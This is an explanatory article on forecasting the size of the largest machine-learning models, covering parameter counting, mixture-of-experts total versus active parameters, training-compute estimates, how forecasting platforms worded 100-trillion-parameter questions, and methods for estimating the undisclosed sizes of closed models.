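# Forecasting the size of the largest machine-learning models: methods, panels and disagreement about growth

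## What model size measures and why it is forecast

The size of a machine-learning model is its number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Since 2020, forecasters have tried to predict the size of the largest models at dates such as 2026 and 2030, and their forecasts for the same date can differ by a factor of a thousand. They differ partly because forecasters count different things and partly because they disagree about whether growth will stay exponential.

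### Counting parameters

A neural network's parameters are mostly weights, which Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between small processing units called neurons. For example, a network might estimate the price of a flat from its floor area and age. Both inputs feed three neurons, which feed one output neuron. Each of the three multiplies the two inputs by its own two weights, adds the products and a constant (a bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, so together they have 6 weights and 3 biases. The output neuron has 3 weights and 1 bias, which brings the total to 13 parameters. Training compares the network's estimates with real prices and repeatedly shifts each parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the error.

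Widening a network adds parameters faster than it adds neurons, because each neuron in one layer usually connects to every neuron in the next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the number of parameters in a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, as 12 × the number of layers × the square of the width. The width is how many numbers represent each piece of text inside the model. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 173.9 billion parameters. This estimate leaves out the table that first turns text into numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives the full count as 174.6 billion.

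The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is about a word or part of one. Kaplan and colleagues' data contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 tokens per word. Developers state the size of a training set in tokens.

### Total and active parameters, and training compute

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) described a layer containing up to thousands of small networks, called experts, and another network that selects a few of them for each input. Such a model has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number of active parameters, which are those used for a given token.

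Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each of these layers and uses two per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. The difference of 34 billion is the six idle experts, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters, and the parts that every token passes through have under 2 billion. More recent models are far sparser. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active, or 3 percent. The active count can also vary within a single model. DeepSeek's later model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing the answer.

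The distinction matters most for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting. As a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, which adds 4N. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues multiplied 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens and got 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the same sum gives 9.7 × 10²⁴. Anyone who put in the total of 1.6 trillion by mistake would overshoot by a factor of 33.

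The formula is rough. It leaves out the computation needed to relate tokens to one another across a long text, which was under a tenth of the total for the models Brown and colleagues considered but grows with the length of the text. It also covers only the main training run, not the reinforcement learning that now follows. For mixture-of-experts models, *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) replaces 6N with a direct count of the operations per token. 6ND is still accurate enough for forecasts whose errors can reach factors of ten.

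### Why size was the usual yardstick

Around 2020, the parameter count was usually the first thing reported about a language model. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) introduced GPT-3 as "the largest known dense language model" and plotted accuracy against parameters. Brown and colleagues described the recent history of their field as growth from 100 million parameters through 1.5 billion and 17 billion to their own 175 billion, with better results at each earlier increase. The research group Epoch AI collected counts for 139 systems in *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. It chose this measure because developers usually published the number or enough detail to work it out, and because earlier research had tied it to performance.

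That research was mainly the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its parameters, data and training compute. In theirs, the loss, which is the error in predicting the next token, is proportional to N raised to the power −0.076, provided the model has enough data. Each doubling of size cut the loss by about 5 percent, and a tenfold increase cut it by about 16 percent. These gains were small, but they were regular enough over several orders of magnitude that a developer could plan around them.

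Another, less obvious reason size worked so well is that most large models of the period had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) pointed out. If the number of tokens, D, hardly varies, the formula 6ND makes training compute roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N. Ranking dense models by size therefore also ranked them by compute, and nobody had to ask which of the two mattered.

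### Why it is a weaker guide to capability now

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a smaller model can outperform a larger one when it is trained on more data. They trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and it also beat a model with 530 billion parameters.

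| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
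| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro (last row) has nine times as many total parameters as GPT-3 (first row) but less than a third as many active ones, and its training used 31 times as much compute.

Developers have also learned to get better performance from each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measured this by dividing the size a reference model would need to match a given model's benchmark scores by that model's actual size. The highest ratio doubled about every three months. The same team later put the doubling time at 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. An independent comparison gives a similar rate. Scientific American reported that the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had 540 billion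 parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, which is about seven halvings in roughly two years.

Models can also improve in ways that have little to do with size. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and a small model allowed to write more can catch up with a larger one. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its smaller Flash version came close to its Pro version on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

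Developers often do not disclose a model's parameter count. According to The Decoder, GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model for which OpenAI withheld it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the pursuit of size to the old race for faster processor clock speeds. The comparison table in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, gives no active parameter count for any of the three closed models it includes.

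Model size still matters for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 obscure facts that a model must store because it cannot derive them by reasoning. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 41 percent for active parameters. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models stored no more facts for their size than older ones, within measurement error. Models therefore need fewer parameters over time to reach a given level of reasoning, but apparently not to store a given amount of factual knowledge.

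One recent result seems to conflict with this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports world knowledge comparable to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's with a third of the total parameters. That fraction excludes 196 billion parameters in a separate memory module, and including them makes the model nearly half the size of the larger one. Li's method is also accurate only to within a factor of about three either way, so a single pair of models cannot settle the question.

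### How forecasters express growth and uncertainty

Writers on model size use three interchangeable measures of growth. The annual factor is the number by which size multiplies in a year. The doubling time is how long size takes to double. Orders of magnitude per year counts factors of ten, so 1 means tenfold growth in a year and 0.5 means growth by a factor of about 3.2.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, estimate that model size grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude per year between 2018 and 2022, or by a factor of about 7.9 (10^0.9) each year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.9 = 4.0 months, which matches the figure they give.

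Modest differences in growth rates compound quickly. Suppose one forecaster expects model size to double every four months and another expects it to double every year (0.3 orders of magnitude). After five years, the first forecast is about 32,000 times today's size and the second is 32 times. The forecasts differ by a factor of about a thousand, even though both assume continued growth.

Forecasters work on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters is as long as the step from 10 trillion to 100 trillion. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a slowdown as a bend. Errors are also easier to interpret as ratios, because "plus or minus 2 trillion" would mean little for models that range from millions of parameters to trillions. Epoch AI grades its estimates of existing models as good to within a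 factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, also expressed a forecast as a ratio, giving a 60 percent chance that the size of frontier models, the most capable general models of their day, would grow less than tenfold over three years.

A fuller forecast gives a median and an interquartile range. If a forecaster's median for the largest model in 2030 is 10 trillion parameters, with an interquartile range of 4 to 40 trillion, the forecaster thinks the true figure is as likely to be above 10 trillion as below it, with a one-in-four chance that it is below 4 trillion and a one-in-four chance that it is above 40 trillion. Half the probability lies outside the range, though some readers treat the range as a set of outer limits. Panel organisers often report the median and interquartile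 range of the members' individual medians. A narrow range then means that the members agree, but each of them may still be very unsure.

Panel organisers usually draw on superforecasters and domain experts. A superforecaster has an exceptional record on past forecasting questions, originally in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, here machine learning, rather than for their forecasting record.

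### What a size forecast is for

The most direct use of a model-size forecast is planning hardware. A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only a small share of its parameters at once, but *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes that all of them must sit in memory. The memory needed for the weights is the total parameter count times the bytes per parameter. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running that model, which has 284 billion parameters, on eight processors with about 64 gibibytes of memory each, or some 550 gigabytes in total. At the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, the weights alone would need 568 gigabytes and would not fit. The model stores most of them in 4 bits, which reduces the need to somewhat over 142 gigabytes. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits, which means at least 21 such processors for the weights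 alone. Someone buying machines to last until 2030 needs a view on whether open models will be twice that size by then or a hundred times.

The computation needed to run a model depends more on its active parameters, at about two operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore needs about 98 billion operations per token, and the Flash version about 26 billion. Erdil estimated that a model of about 100 trillion parameters, 50 times the size of GPT-4, could run on 2024 hardware at around $3,000 per million output tokens, when OpenAI was charging $10 for GPT-4o. Anyone who forecasts wide use of 100-trillion-parameter models must therefore also expect hardware to become much cheaper or customers to pay much more.

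Size forecasts are also used to forecast capability. Villalobos and colleagues gave this as their reason for studying size, and in 2022 capability could be inferred fairly directly from size. The inference now needs a correction. If the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score halves every 3.5 months, a new model can match one from a year earlier that was eleven times as large. This effect is bigger than the fastest growth in size that Villalobos and colleagues measured. If Li is right, no such correction applies to factual knowledge, and a forecast of total parameters is still a fair forecast of how much the largest models will be able to store.

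## Defining which model counts as the largest

Forecasters must first decide which models count before they can predict the size of the largest one. Forecasting platforms do this in a question's resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer. One word in those rules can change the answer by a factor of more than 300. Models took almost three years to grow that much, even at the fastest rate Villalobos and colleagues measured.

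### The 100-trillion-parameter questions

Barnett's *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (2020) opened on 22 February 2020 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. The largest language model at the time had 17 billion parameters, so a Yes required a model almost 6,000 times larger in under six years. Metaculus resolved the question Yes on 28 March 2022, with 203 forecasters and a community forecast of 90 percent. Yet Kimi K3, a model from four years later, has fewer than 3 trillion parameters.

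The Yes was most probably based on BaGuaLu, which fits both the date and the size. BaGuaLu is a system for training mixture-of-experts models on China's New Generation Sunway supercomputer, and a team from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and two other Chinese institutions published it that spring. According to The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence*, the team trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters and showed that the system could also handle models with 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion. They were aiming for models with over 100 trillion parameters, which they called "brain-scale" because a human brain has about that many synapses.

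Accounts differ on whether anyone trained the 174-trillion-parameter model. The original paper claimed only the ability to train it. The Decoder wrote that BaGuaLu "could soon be used" to train the first models above 100 trillion parameters, while the South China Morning Post reported that the team had already trained one. Team members later wrote in the Chinese abstract of Ma, Zhai and colleagues' *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models* that they had trained the model, but in the English abstract that they had proposed it. Most likely, they ran it long enough to show that it fitted on the machine and that training steps worked, and then stopped.

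Another candidate had appeared four months earlier. In *Persia*, Lian, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested a recommender system with 100 trillion parameters. Recommender systems pick which videos or advertisements to show someone. Nearly all the parameters were in lookup tables, which hold a row of numbers for each user, video or other item. The neural network that processed those rows had 12 million parameters. With 128 numbers to a row, the tables had about 780 billion rows, and the team filled them by adding random IDs to an advertising dataset of 44 million records. For every row to be used even once, each record would have needed nearly 18,000 IDs that appeared in no other record.

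At that size, Lian and colleagues measured how fast the system processed its training data, but not how accurate its predictions were. They needed at least 200 terabytes of memory, so they rented a cluster from Google that included 30 machines with 12 terabytes each. Barnett's question stayed open after the paper came out, so either Metaculus did not accept Persia or nobody proposed it.

In January 2023 Metaculus opened a narrower question with the same threshold and deadline, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters...?* The word "dense" rules out BaGuaLu's mixture-of-experts models and greatly increases the compute required. Even with only the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, far too few for a model of that size, training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 19 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

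The Metaculus community put the chance at 28 percent in one 2025 snapshot and 15 percent in a later one. In the earlier snapshot, the middle half of forecasters ranged from 16.5 to 35 percent. No developer had announced such a model by the deadline of 1 January 2026, and the largest dense models with published sizes have about 540 billion parameters, so the public record supports resolving the question as No. Forecasters' estimates for the dense question typically differed by less than 20 percentage points. Without the word "dense", they would all have answered Yes, because Metaculus had already resolved that version as Yes.

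### What traders objected to

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, asked its own version of the question, *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists by the end of 2025?* "Exists" is a weaker condition than "trained", so anyone who accepted the Metaculus resolution should have given it a probability close to 100 percent. One commenter instead gave the record as 10 trillion parameters, for M6-10T, which Alibaba had trained in ten days on 512 processors. The market price in a later snapshot was 6 percent.

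The comments under the market show how loosely its creator had defined it. One trader proposed merging 1,400 copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, into a mixture-of-experts model that used two of them at a time, and then training the result a little. The reply was that this would count if it reached 100 trillion parameters. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, so 1,400 copies would fall just short, at 98 trillion. Another commenter pointed out that a model exists as soon as someone sets its initial parameters, before any training. A third told the creator that the question had never required the model to be any good.

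Some traders bet on No because they thought a model with 100 trillion parameters would be too expensive to build as a joke and too unprofitable to build seriously. That argument leaves out research teams who build a huge model to demonstrate their training system, as the teams behind Persia and BaGuaLu did. One hundred trillion is an attractive target for such a demonstration because it is a round number and matches the number of synapses in the brain.

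The largest model on the day Metaculus resolved Barnett's question could have been any of these:

| What counts | Largest on 28 March 2022 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense language models | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion |
| Mixture-of-experts models with a completed training run | M6-10T | 10 trillion |
| Recommenders that companies had reported building | Facebook's recommender | 12 trillion |
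| Recommenders run in a speed test | Persia | 100 trillion |
| Any model that a training system could handle | BaGuaLu | 174 trillion |

The highest figure is about 330 times the lowest. The same ambiguity affects Metaculus's forecast for 2030, because a forecaster who starts from 174 trillion has to assume far less growth to reach a given size than one who starts from Kimi K3.

### Secret sizes and shifting names

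A precise question can still fail if nobody publishes the answer. *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have?* (RyanBeck, 2022) collected forecasts from 70 people, with a median of 1,765 billion parameters. OpenAI withheld the figure, and Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in January 2025. The median is very close to the 1.8 trillion that traders on Manifold treated as common knowledge, so the forecasters probably adopted that figure. They may well have been right, but Metaculus could not score their forecasts.

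Model names can also be ambiguous, because developers often release several models under one name. "The size of DeepSeek-V4", for example, could refer to either Flash or Pro, whose sizes differ by almost a factor of six. In March 2022 Metaculus opened *How many parameters will the latest version of the Chinese Wu Dao...?*, which asked about the model's size by the end of 2023. It drew 39 forecasters and resolved on 4 January 2024. The wording implies that the successor to Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, would also be a single model with a single size.

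Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* specified in advance that only the first GPT-5 OpenAI released would count. It excluded later variants and distillations, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The market would be void if OpenAI had not released GPT-5 by 2030.

### Choices in writing the question

Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs and, if Li is right, roughly how many facts it can store. Developers of open models nearly always publish the figure, but it can be inflated by adding idle experts, which require little extra computation, as the Llama 2 proposal illustrates. Active parameters are harder to inflate because each one adds to the computation for every training token. They are a better guide to computing costs, but their number can vary within one model, as it does in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

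A question needs to define whichever parameter count it uses. In Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters...?*, "activation parameters" include every expert that could be active in any pass through the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters by that definition, but 49 billion by the usual definition of active parameters.

Restricting a question to dense models avoids the choice between total and active parameter counts, which are the same for these models. It also allows a fair comparison with GPT-3 and its predecessors. However, developers now build their biggest models as mixtures of experts, so a forecast for dense models would miss most of the growth since 2022.

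A question writer can exclude models made only to set a size record by requiring that the model be useful. Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) counted total parameters but accepted only models that are "pretty good". It ruled out "exceedingly large but useless models", such as an uploaded file of 100 trillion random weights. It also named the record holder at the time, Kimi K2 with 1 trillion parameters, which gives traders a good idea of what qualifies. "Pretty good" is still a matter of taste, and traders would disagree about whether a very large but mediocre model counts. A minimum amount of training data is easier to check, although a model can meet it and still be bad.

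There is a reasonable case for counting recommender systems. Training adjusts the rows of a lookup table just as it adjusts other parameters, and companies pay for the memory. Lian and colleagues wrote that each jump in the size of recommenders had brought a significant gain in quality. Recommenders are also still among the largest models. *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (2025) mentions an advertising model with up to 3.2 trillion parameters, more than Kimi K3 has. But over 98 percent of those parameters are in lookup tables, which leaves less than 64 billion for everything else. The tables grow with the number of users and items, and enlarging them adds almost no computation, so a forecaster interested in language models learns little from their growth.

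Unreleased models are the hardest to rule on. Barnett's word "trained" covers them, and including them makes sense for anyone who wants to know what developers can build. But a company could pass the threshold in private, and the platform would then resolve the question incorrectly without anyone outside noticing. Requiring a release makes the answer checkable but delays it until the developer releases the model. Relying on a public dataset has a similar effect, since Epoch AI includes only notable models that their developers have announced.

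When a developer keeps a model's size secret, someone else has to decide what figure to use. The creator of the 100-trillion market on Manifold promised to use the best available estimates and to poll researchers at the top AI laboratories. But researchers who know the figure may not be free to share it, and the others would be guessing. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a firmer procedure for its question on whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP of compute before June 2027. If the developer gives no figure, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate. They then date the answer to the model's publication and void later forecasts, so nobody gains by forecasting after the model is out.

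Relying on a single authority to resolve a forecasting question is risky. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained...?* (2024), which set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, depended on a government finding. The community forecast was 90 percent when Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump had that day revoked the executive order that required developers to report such models.

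Estimates also have a margin of error. Li's method has a margin of a factor of three, so if it gives an estimate of 80 trillion parameters, forecasters cannot tell whether the model has passed 100 trillion. A question that asks for a number avoids this problem, because an error in the estimate shifts the answer a little rather than flipping it from No to Yes.

### A model question

The following wording takes total parameters as its measure, since they are the count that developers publish most often and the one that matters for memory: "How many total parameters will the largest AI model released before 1 January 2031 have?" Its resolution criteria would be:

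1. Count every parameter that training adjusted, including those in idle experts. Leave out lookup tables with rows for individual users or items.
2. Treat each separately released set of parameters as its own model, whatever its name. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion, is an example of a model that counts.
3. Require at least one training token for every ten parameters, counted from when the model reached its full size.
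4. Require that people outside the developer could use or download the model before the deadline.
5. Take the developer's published figure. If there is none, use Epoch AI's central estimate six months after the deadline, and if Epoch AI has none, the median estimate of three people named when the question opens.

The training minimum in the third rule is deliberately low. Gopher had slightly more than one token per parameter, ten times the requirement, and even a model with 530 billion parameters would pass easily on the 300 billion tokens that were usual around 2021. Applied to the cases above, with the deadline moved to suit each, the rules give these results:

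| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BaGuaLu, 174 trillion | Excluded | It would have needed 17.4 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as Chinchilla used that year |
| Persia, 100 trillion | Counts as 12 million at most | The rest is in lookup tables |
| Advertising model, 3.2 trillion | Counts as under 64 billion at most | The rest is in lookup tables |
| Random weights, 100 trillion | Excluded | No training |
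| Merged copies of Llama 2, 100 trillion | Excluded | A little training falls far short of 10 trillion tokens |
| GPT-4 | Counts, at an estimated size | OpenAI published no figure |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Counts as 1.6 trillion | The larger version is a model in its own right |

Someone could make the merged Llama 2 qualify by paying for the training it lacks. With two copies active at a time, or about 140 billion parameters, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Few people would pay for that much compute to win a bet, since it is nearly as much as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

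M6-10T is less clear-cut. It would need 1 trillion training tokens to qualify, about three times the usual number for its time, so it would probably fail, although Alibaba finished training it and reported good results. A lower minimum would include it, but would also make it easier to qualify with a model built only to set a record. The memory module of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a borderline case for the first rule. Its 196 billion parameters count because they store general knowledge, not records of particular users or items. If developers start putting most of a language model's parameters into such modules, total size could grow quickly with little extra computation. Forecasters would then need a companion question about active parameters to distinguish this growth from growth that requires more computation.

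## Finding the size of today's models

Forecasters usually start from the size of today's largest model and multiply it by the growth they expect. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish their models' sizes, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their flagship models secret. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 range from 1.5 trillion to 9.7 trillion parameters.

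### Published sizes

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had 1 trillion parameters in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source 'Kimi K2 Thinking' AI with a trillion parameters* (2025). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the developer's page for its July 2026 model, lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. The active count rose from 32 billion in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, a slightly larger factor than the rise in the total. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, from November 2026, still has 2.8 trillion total parameters.

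Other developers are not far behind. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion. In Europe, Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones (Mistral, 2025). Its replacement, Large 4, has 1 trillion (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) lists the sizes of 35 open models, including GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is still among the largest dense models.

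| Open-weight model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | — | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | DeepSeek |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | — | Prothom Alo |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | — | The Next Web |
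| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Moonshot AI |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | — | Nikolić |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | about 730 billion, with its memory module | 8 to 16 billion | DeepSeek |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | Mistral |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | Nikolić |

Anyone can check a model's total parameter count by counting the numbers in the downloaded files, but active parameter counts are easier to get wrong. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 but before it released the weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and 2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 896 is 50 billion. This calculation treats every parameter as part of an expert. The true figure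 is 104 billion, which implies that about 55 billion parameters are in the parts every token passes through. Using the 50 billion estimate in the formula 6ND would give about half the real training compute.

### Secret sizes and leaks

Since OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, it has become normal for developers to keep the sizes of the most widely used models secret. Google and Alibaba publish the sizes of their open Gemma and Qwen models, but not those of Gemini and Qwen3.6 Max. Developers want to protect their designs, and Nikolić suggests they also have a commercial motive, since an outsider who knew a model's size could estimate what it costs to run and compare that with the price.

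Some undisclosed sizes leak, such as the unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. A forecaster who relies on a leak assumes that the source knew the number, was counting total parameters, and meant the released model rather than a prototype. Relying on an executive's remark requires the same assumptions, and the executive may also be rounding up or talking about a planned model.

Epoch AI grades the accuracy of its entries. Our World in Data explains that estimates based on a detailed leak or an engineer's comments on a podcast get the middle grade, meaning they could be off by a factor of ten either way. For GPT-4, that range would be 180 billion to 18 trillion parameters. Guesses based on similarly capable models get the lowest grade. Each entry gets a single grade for its compute, parameters and training data, based on the least certain of the three, so a model with a poor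 grade may still have a reliable parameter count.

### Price and speed

The processors running a model must read all its active parameters from memory to write each token. Suppose a developer's machines can read 20 terabytes per second and store each parameter in one byte. A model with 200 billion active parameters then requires reading 0.2 terabytes per token, so a user gets at most 100 tokens per second. An outsider who measures 100 tokens per second can reverse the calculation and conclude that the model has at most 200 billion active parameters.

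The estimate depends on guesses about the equipment and how the developer uses it. If the developer stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit rises to 400 billion, and if it spreads the work over twice as many processors, the limit doubles again. The developer may also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, in which case speed no longer indicates the large model's size. Estimates based on price also depend on an unknown profit margin. Li estimates that the whole approach is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

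Erdil used this approach for Epoch AI in late 2024. GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than GPT-4, and Erdil estimated that it had about 200 billion parameters and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. Both estimates are far below GPT-4's supposed 1.8 trillion, so Erdil concluded that frontier models had become much smaller. Doubling the estimates would not change that conclusion, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 800 billion, would still be less than half the size of GPT-4. The conclusion would be wrong if the leaked figure for GPT-4 were much too high.

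The relation between price and size also changes quickly. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, about a fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in 2024. A forecaster who assumed that price was still proportional to size, and started from Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, would estimate 42 billion for Large 4, which is too low by a factor of 24. That figure may be a reasonable estimate of Large 4's active parameters, since Large 3 has 41 billion. Price and speed mostly reflect how much computation each token needs, which is a poor guide to the total parameter count of a very sparse model.

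### Recall of obscure facts

Li's fact-recall study tries to measure a model's total number of parameters directly, from the facts the model has stored. Li cites estimates that each parameter can hold between 2 and 3.6 bits of factual knowledge, and calculates that storing the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits. Nobody can test a model on everything it knows, so Li asked a sample of questions and compared the scores with those of open models of known size.

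The 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of 200. An easy one asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*. A harder one asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded, and many of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, most of them easy. Another 557 came from the public database Wikidata and 345 from records of computer scientists. Li added the rest by hand or from earlier work.

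Li used six reference models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the questions into tiers. For example, a question belongs in the fourth tier if a model with 235 billion parameters gets it right and one with 32 billion does not. No reference model could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

In the first version of the study, from April 2026, a correct answer earned 1 point, a partly correct one half a point, a refusal nothing and a wrong answer −1. Li averaged the points within each tier and then across tiers, and fitted a line to the scores of 89 open models:

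A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

where A is the score and N the total number of parameters in billions. The line predicts a score of 0.573 for a model with 1 trillion parameters. It fitted well, with size explaining 92 percent of the variation in scores. Li then ran it in reverse to get sizes for closed models. The estimate of 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 corresponds to a score of about 0.718.

Using the line to estimate a model's size from its score magnifies errors in the score. A tenfold increase in size adds only 0.147 to the score, so an increase of 0.01 in the score raises the estimated size by 17 percent.

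### How 9.7 trillion became 1.5 trillion

In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code with two corrections. They estimated that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Their estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.1 trillion, down from Li's 4.0 trillion.

The most important correction concerned negative scores. Small models guess at hard questions and get them wrong, so their averages in the hard tiers fall below zero. Li's paper said it kept those averages, but the code replaced them with zero. Benjamin and Lawrence found that this raised the scores of models with under 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, while models with over 500 billion gained only 0.06. The change therefore made scores rise less with size. Without it, a tenfold increase in size adds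 about 0.28 to the score, nearly twice as much as with it.

Suppose a closed model scores 0.1 more than an open model with 1 trillion parameters. Its estimated size is 4.8 trillion parameters on Li's flatter line and 2.3 trillion on the steeper one. The gap between the two estimates widens as the closed model's lead grows, which is why estimates for the strongest models fell most in the reanalysis.

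The other correction was to remove 131 faulty questions. Most were about researchers who share a name with another researcher in the same field. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and Greenland was the only accepted answer, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Such questions penalise a knowledgeable model for a reasonable answer, but removing them had little effect on the estimates. Li later calculated that removing the floor alone lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion parameters (the figure without extended reasoning) to 1.9 trillion. Removing the faulty questions as well lowered it to 1.5 trillion.

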